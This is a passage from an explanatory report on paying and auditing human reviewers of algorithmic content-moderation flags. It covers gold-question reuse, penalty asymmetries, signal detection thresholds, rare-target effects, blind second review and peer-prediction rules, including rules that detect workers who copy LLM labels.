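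Workers can also learn which items are tests. Gold questions take effort to produce, so requesters tend to reuse a small set, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers spot the repeats. If an employer has 50 planted errors and shows each reviewer ten per shift, five reviewers who each see a different ten could together list all 50 after one shift.

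Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that does this automatically. It shares information between workers through a server, which infers which questions are gold. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers who identify gold questions together can concentrate on them, which makes the test useless. In Checco and colleagues' experiment, however, workers who used the tool spent more time on the marked questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. An employer whose reviewers used such a tool would still be unable to infer from the test how well they handle ordinary items.

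The usual remedy is to produce test items faster than workers can learn to recognize them. Software can generate new ones by altering items people have already settled, and a person decides which alterations to use. For flags, this could mean reversing the algorithm's mark on audited items and retiring each item after a few uses.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake, and employers often penalize them differently. Suppose a moderator loses 10 points for leaving up a post that breaks the rules and 2 points for removing one that doesn't. If *p* is the chance that a flagged post is a violation, the average losses are:

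upholding the flag: 2 × (1 − p)

overriding it: 10 × p

Upholding a flag loses fewer points on average than overriding it whenever *p* is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If a flag is right only 20% of the time, the moderator loses an average of 1.6 points by upholding it and 2 points by overriding it. Unless checking a post takes less effort than 1.6 points are worth, the moderator does best to uphold such flags without reading the posts, and four out of five of the posts removed this way will be harmless.

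With the penalties reversed, the threshold is 83%, and the moderator would override a flag that is right 80% of the time. So unequal penalties can lead moderators to accept every flag or override every flag, depending on which mistake carries the larger penalty.

If a missed violation does five times as much harm as a wrongful removal, upholding these flags is also the better policy for the employer when nobody has time to check. The scheme becomes a problem when the penalties reflect which mistakes the employer discovers. Users report violent posts that stay up, but may never see the harmless ones that a moderator removed. Suppose both mistakes cost 10 points, and the employer discovers half of the missed violations but only 5% of the wrongful removals. The expected penalties are then 5 points and 0.5 points, and the threshold for upholding falls to 9%. An employer that wants equal expected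 penalties has to look equally hard for both mistakes.

### The general formula

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, extends this rule to reviewers who have looked at the item. It measures the strength of the evidence as a ratio: how many times likelier the reviewer would be to see this evidence if the post were a violation than if it were harmless. To earn the most on average, the reviewer should uphold the flag when that ratio is above:

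β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((reward for a correct clearance + penalty for a wrongful removal) ÷ (reward for a correct removal + penalty for a missed violation))

The example has no rewards and *p* is 0.2, so β is 4 × (2 ÷ 10), or 0.8. A moderator who hasn't read the post has no evidence either way, which is a ratio of 1. That is above 0.8, so they uphold the flag.

The same formula shows why reviewers miss the mistakes of a good algorithm. Now the reviewer is looking for wrong flags, and only 1% of flags are wrong. If overriding a correct flag is as bad as accepting a wrong one, β is 99. The reviewer should then override a flag only if the evidence is at least 99 times as likely when the flag is wrong as when it is correct.

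How many wrong flags that catches depends on the reviewer's *sensitivity*, *d′*, which measures how easily they can tell wrong flags from correct ones. If the evidence varies in the usual bell-shaped way:

share of wrong flags caught = Φ(d′ ÷ 2 − ln β ÷ d′)

share of correct flags overridden = Φ(−d′ ÷ 2 − ln β ÷ d′)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a *d′* of 2, a reviewer would be right 84% of the time if half of the flags were wrong and both mistakes cost the same. This is what the same reviewer does with 1,000 flags, ten of them wrong:

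| Cost of missing a wrong flag, relative to overriding a correct one | Wrong flags caught (of 10) | Correct flags overridden (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 times as high | 5.8 | 36 |
| 99 times as high | 8.4 | 157 |

When the penalties for upholding a wrong flag and overriding a correct one are equal, a reviewer trying to earn the most upholds nine of the ten wrong flags even after reading them. A higher penalty for upholding wrong flags leads the reviewer to catch more of them, but also to override many more correct ones. In this model, money changes only the reviewer's threshold for overriding a flag. To catch more wrong flags without overriding more correct ones, the reviewer would have to get better at telling them apart, for example through training or by spending longer on each item.

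### Experiments with rare targets

People become more reluctant to report something when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Participants looked for targets that appeared in either about half of the images or at most 30% of them. They required more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

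Telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing when they are constantly told that nothing was there. Instant feedback on a queue of good flags might have the same effect on reviewers. In some experiments, a short burst of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets when they became rare again. Planted errors could have a similar effect on reviewers.

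A few experiments also changed the payoffs. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a target appeared and how much participants gained or lost by detecting or missing it. Participants detected fewer targets when targets were rarer. Once the researchers allowed for how people perceive gains and losses, participants' choices maximised their expected reward, as the formula assumes.

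In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) ran four online experiments with 36 participants each. People searched under a time limit for three possible targets, some rarer than others, and earned points towards entries in a £25 lottery. When rarer targets were worth more points, participants found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets were worth the same. But rarity still affected performance more than the reward did. The stakes were small, so a larger reward might have had more effect.

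The evidence on rewards is mixed, though. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which higher rewards restored the detection of rare targets, and two others with contradictory results. None of these payoff experiments gave participants algorithmic flags. They support the idea that extra pay for catching rare mistakes can help, but an employer can't use them to set the amount.

### Answer keys from colleagues who saw the flag

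When employers have no trusted answers to check a reviewer's decisions against, they sometimes treat colleagues' decisions as correct. If those colleagues saw the same algorithmic flag, paying the reviewer for agreeing with them rewards following the flag.

Suppose flags are right 80% of the time, and a colleague upholds 95% of them whether they are right or wrong. A reviewer who upholds every flag unread will agree with that colleague 95% of the time. A perfect reviewer, who upholds every correct flag and overrides every wrong one, will agree only 77% of the time. If reviewers are paid for agreeing with colleagues, the perfect reviewer will earn less than the one who upholds every flag unread.

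An auditor who sees the flag and the reviewer's decision before judging the item can bias the answer key in the same way. If the auditor also has too little time to check the item, the audit will show high accuracy because both the reviewer and the auditor have followed the algorithm.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe the same problem among students who grade each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade on those, they will agree without reading the argument. A flag is even easier to coordinate on because all reviewers see the same one.

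### Blind second review

The simplest way to protect the answer key is to have a second person judge the item without seeing the flag or the first decision. Suppose this person is right 85% of the time. A reviewer who upholds every flag without reading the item would agree with them 71% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would agree 85% of the time, so reviewers again have a financial reason to check.

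The second person's mistakes weaken the incentive to check. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time after checking makes five more correct decisions per hundred than one who follows every flag, but if the two people's mistakes are independent, checking adds only 3.5 matches per hundred. At 10p for each match, the reviewer gains 0.35p per item from checking, which is too little to justify a check that takes effort worth 1p.

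Two such people agree on about three quarters of items, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. The employer can send the rest to a third person. These figures hold only if the two people's mistakes are independent. If both misread the same dialect, they will agree on the wrong answer. The second person must also make an effort and be unable to guess the flag, so the employer has to mix in posts that the algorithm passed.

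Second readings can reduce missed targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs of people missed significantly fewer signs of cancer in mammograms than individuals did. But the employer pays for two decisions on every item read twice, so blind review is easier to afford for a sample than for the whole queue.

### Peer-prediction payments

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules meant to reward honest effort without trusted answers. They pay reviewers according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest rule pays for every match, so reviewers can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer every time.

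A better rule subtracts the matches one would expect anyway. It pays a reviewer for agreeing with a colleague on the same item and deducts money if their answers match on two different items. Reviewers who always answer "violation" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Other rules also ask reviewers to predict their colleagues' answers and pay them for accurate predictions.

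None of this solves the problem that reviewers see the same flag. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that when people share a signal that takes little effort to observe, no payment rule based only on their reports can guarantee that everyone earns the most by making an honest effort, unless the designer knows in advance how people's judgements are distributed. Their proof uses a signal that everyone sees and that is unrelated to the truth. They say the results extend to signals that are partly informative, as flags are.

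Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, avoid this problem by also using the AI's own answers. Their rule makes the same comparison, but only between items that the AI labelled the same way. People who copy the AI give the same answer to all of these items, so they match just as often on different items as on the same one and earn nothing.

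Suppose half of the posts in a queue are violations and the algorithm flags half of the queue. The algorithm is right 80% of the time on flagged and unflagged posts alike, and people who judge for themselves are right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. If everyone behaves the same way, their average scores per hundred comparisons are:

| What everyone does | Matches on the same item | After subtracting matches on different items | Same rule, within each AI label |
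|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "violation" | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the algorithm | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Judges independently | 74.5 | 24.5 | 15.7 |

Only the last rule pays more for independent judgement than for copying, but its reward shrinks as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time, honest reviewers would score about 1, so the employer would have to pay about 16 times as much per point to give them the same reward.

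The rule also depends on assumptions about how people's answers and the AI's are related. It can rule out every form of cheating only if the employer's AI labels account for essentially all of the correlation between a cheater's AI answers and anyone else's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it generally fails. A weaker condition did hold when the cheater and the employer used the same model. After accounting for the employer's AI labels, two people's answers were more closely related than a person's answers were to an AI's, or one AI's to another's.

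That condition protects only against simple strategies, such as copying the AI on some items and judging the others honestly. It doesn't cover people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's. Reviewers of flags normally do this, though Zhang and colleagues consider it complex and impractical. Flags are an easier case in one respect, because the employer knows which label each reviewer saw and doesn't have to guess which model they consulted, unless the reviewer also uses their own chatbot.

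Zhang and colleagues tested the rule by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. In a dataset of people's preferences between AI answers, an honest worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time under the rule, compared with 70% at best under the other methods. The gap was narrower on toxic comments, at 91% to 89%. Some real workers still scored below the average cheater, so an employer that cut pay based on these scores would penalize some honest people. Nobody in the test was working for the payment, so it shows how well the rule detects copying, but not whether it would make people check.

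Experiments with real participants have had mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several studies in which people paid by peer prediction reported honestly, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

They recommend a simpler scheme that pays reviewers a flat sum for most items and, on a random few, pays according to agreement with a trusted evaluator. They proved that this scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining such evaluations with any of the peer-prediction rules they examined. Reviewers gain nothing by coordinating when unaudited items pay a flat sum, so the audits don't have to outweigh that temptation. Peer prediction could still be cheaper in some cases, because one expert's answer may cost much more than several from ordinary workers, as *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out.

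### When an AI grades the work

An employer short of trusted auditors might ask an AI to grade its reviewers. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, tested how people respond to AI grading. They recruited 1,491 Americans online who volunteered to write a fundraising message for a food bank. The researchers randomly varied whether people or an AI would rate the messages, and whether ratings affected pay. Volunteers with performance pay earned 1 cent per rating point, up to $1, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best.

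Evaluation by AI reduced effort by 11% to 14% among volunteers who were less committed to the cause. They spent 36 seconds less on their message without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it. It had no detectable effect on the more committed volunteers. The researchers measured commitment by asking how much the government should prioritise food shortages over other problems, then split the volunteers at the median.

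Performance pay led people to write for longer but did not close the gap. Across all volunteers, it added about 42 seconds when people rated the messages and 26 seconds when the AI did. The results for quality are less worrying. Among less committed volunteers, AI evaluation lowered the messages' ratings by about 3.5 points out of 100 without performance pay, but made no measurable difference with it. Writing time was also only weakly related to quality, so spending 40 seconds less doesn't imply a much worse message.

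Volunteers thought the AI was worse at recognising good messages. Differences in that belief accounted for about a quarter of the reduction in time. Telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages did not help.

These results carry over to paid reviewers only in part. The participants were volunteers doing a single creative task for at most a small bonus, and Abel and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to ordinary jobs. The AI also graded their work rather than giving them flags to review, and how moving a message is depends on taste. Planted errors have known answers, so reviewers may not mind software counting how many they caught.

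Reviewers would have more reason for doubt if an AI judged whether each override was right. A model similar to the one that produced the flags is likely to make some of the same mistakes, and would then mark reviewers down for correcting them.
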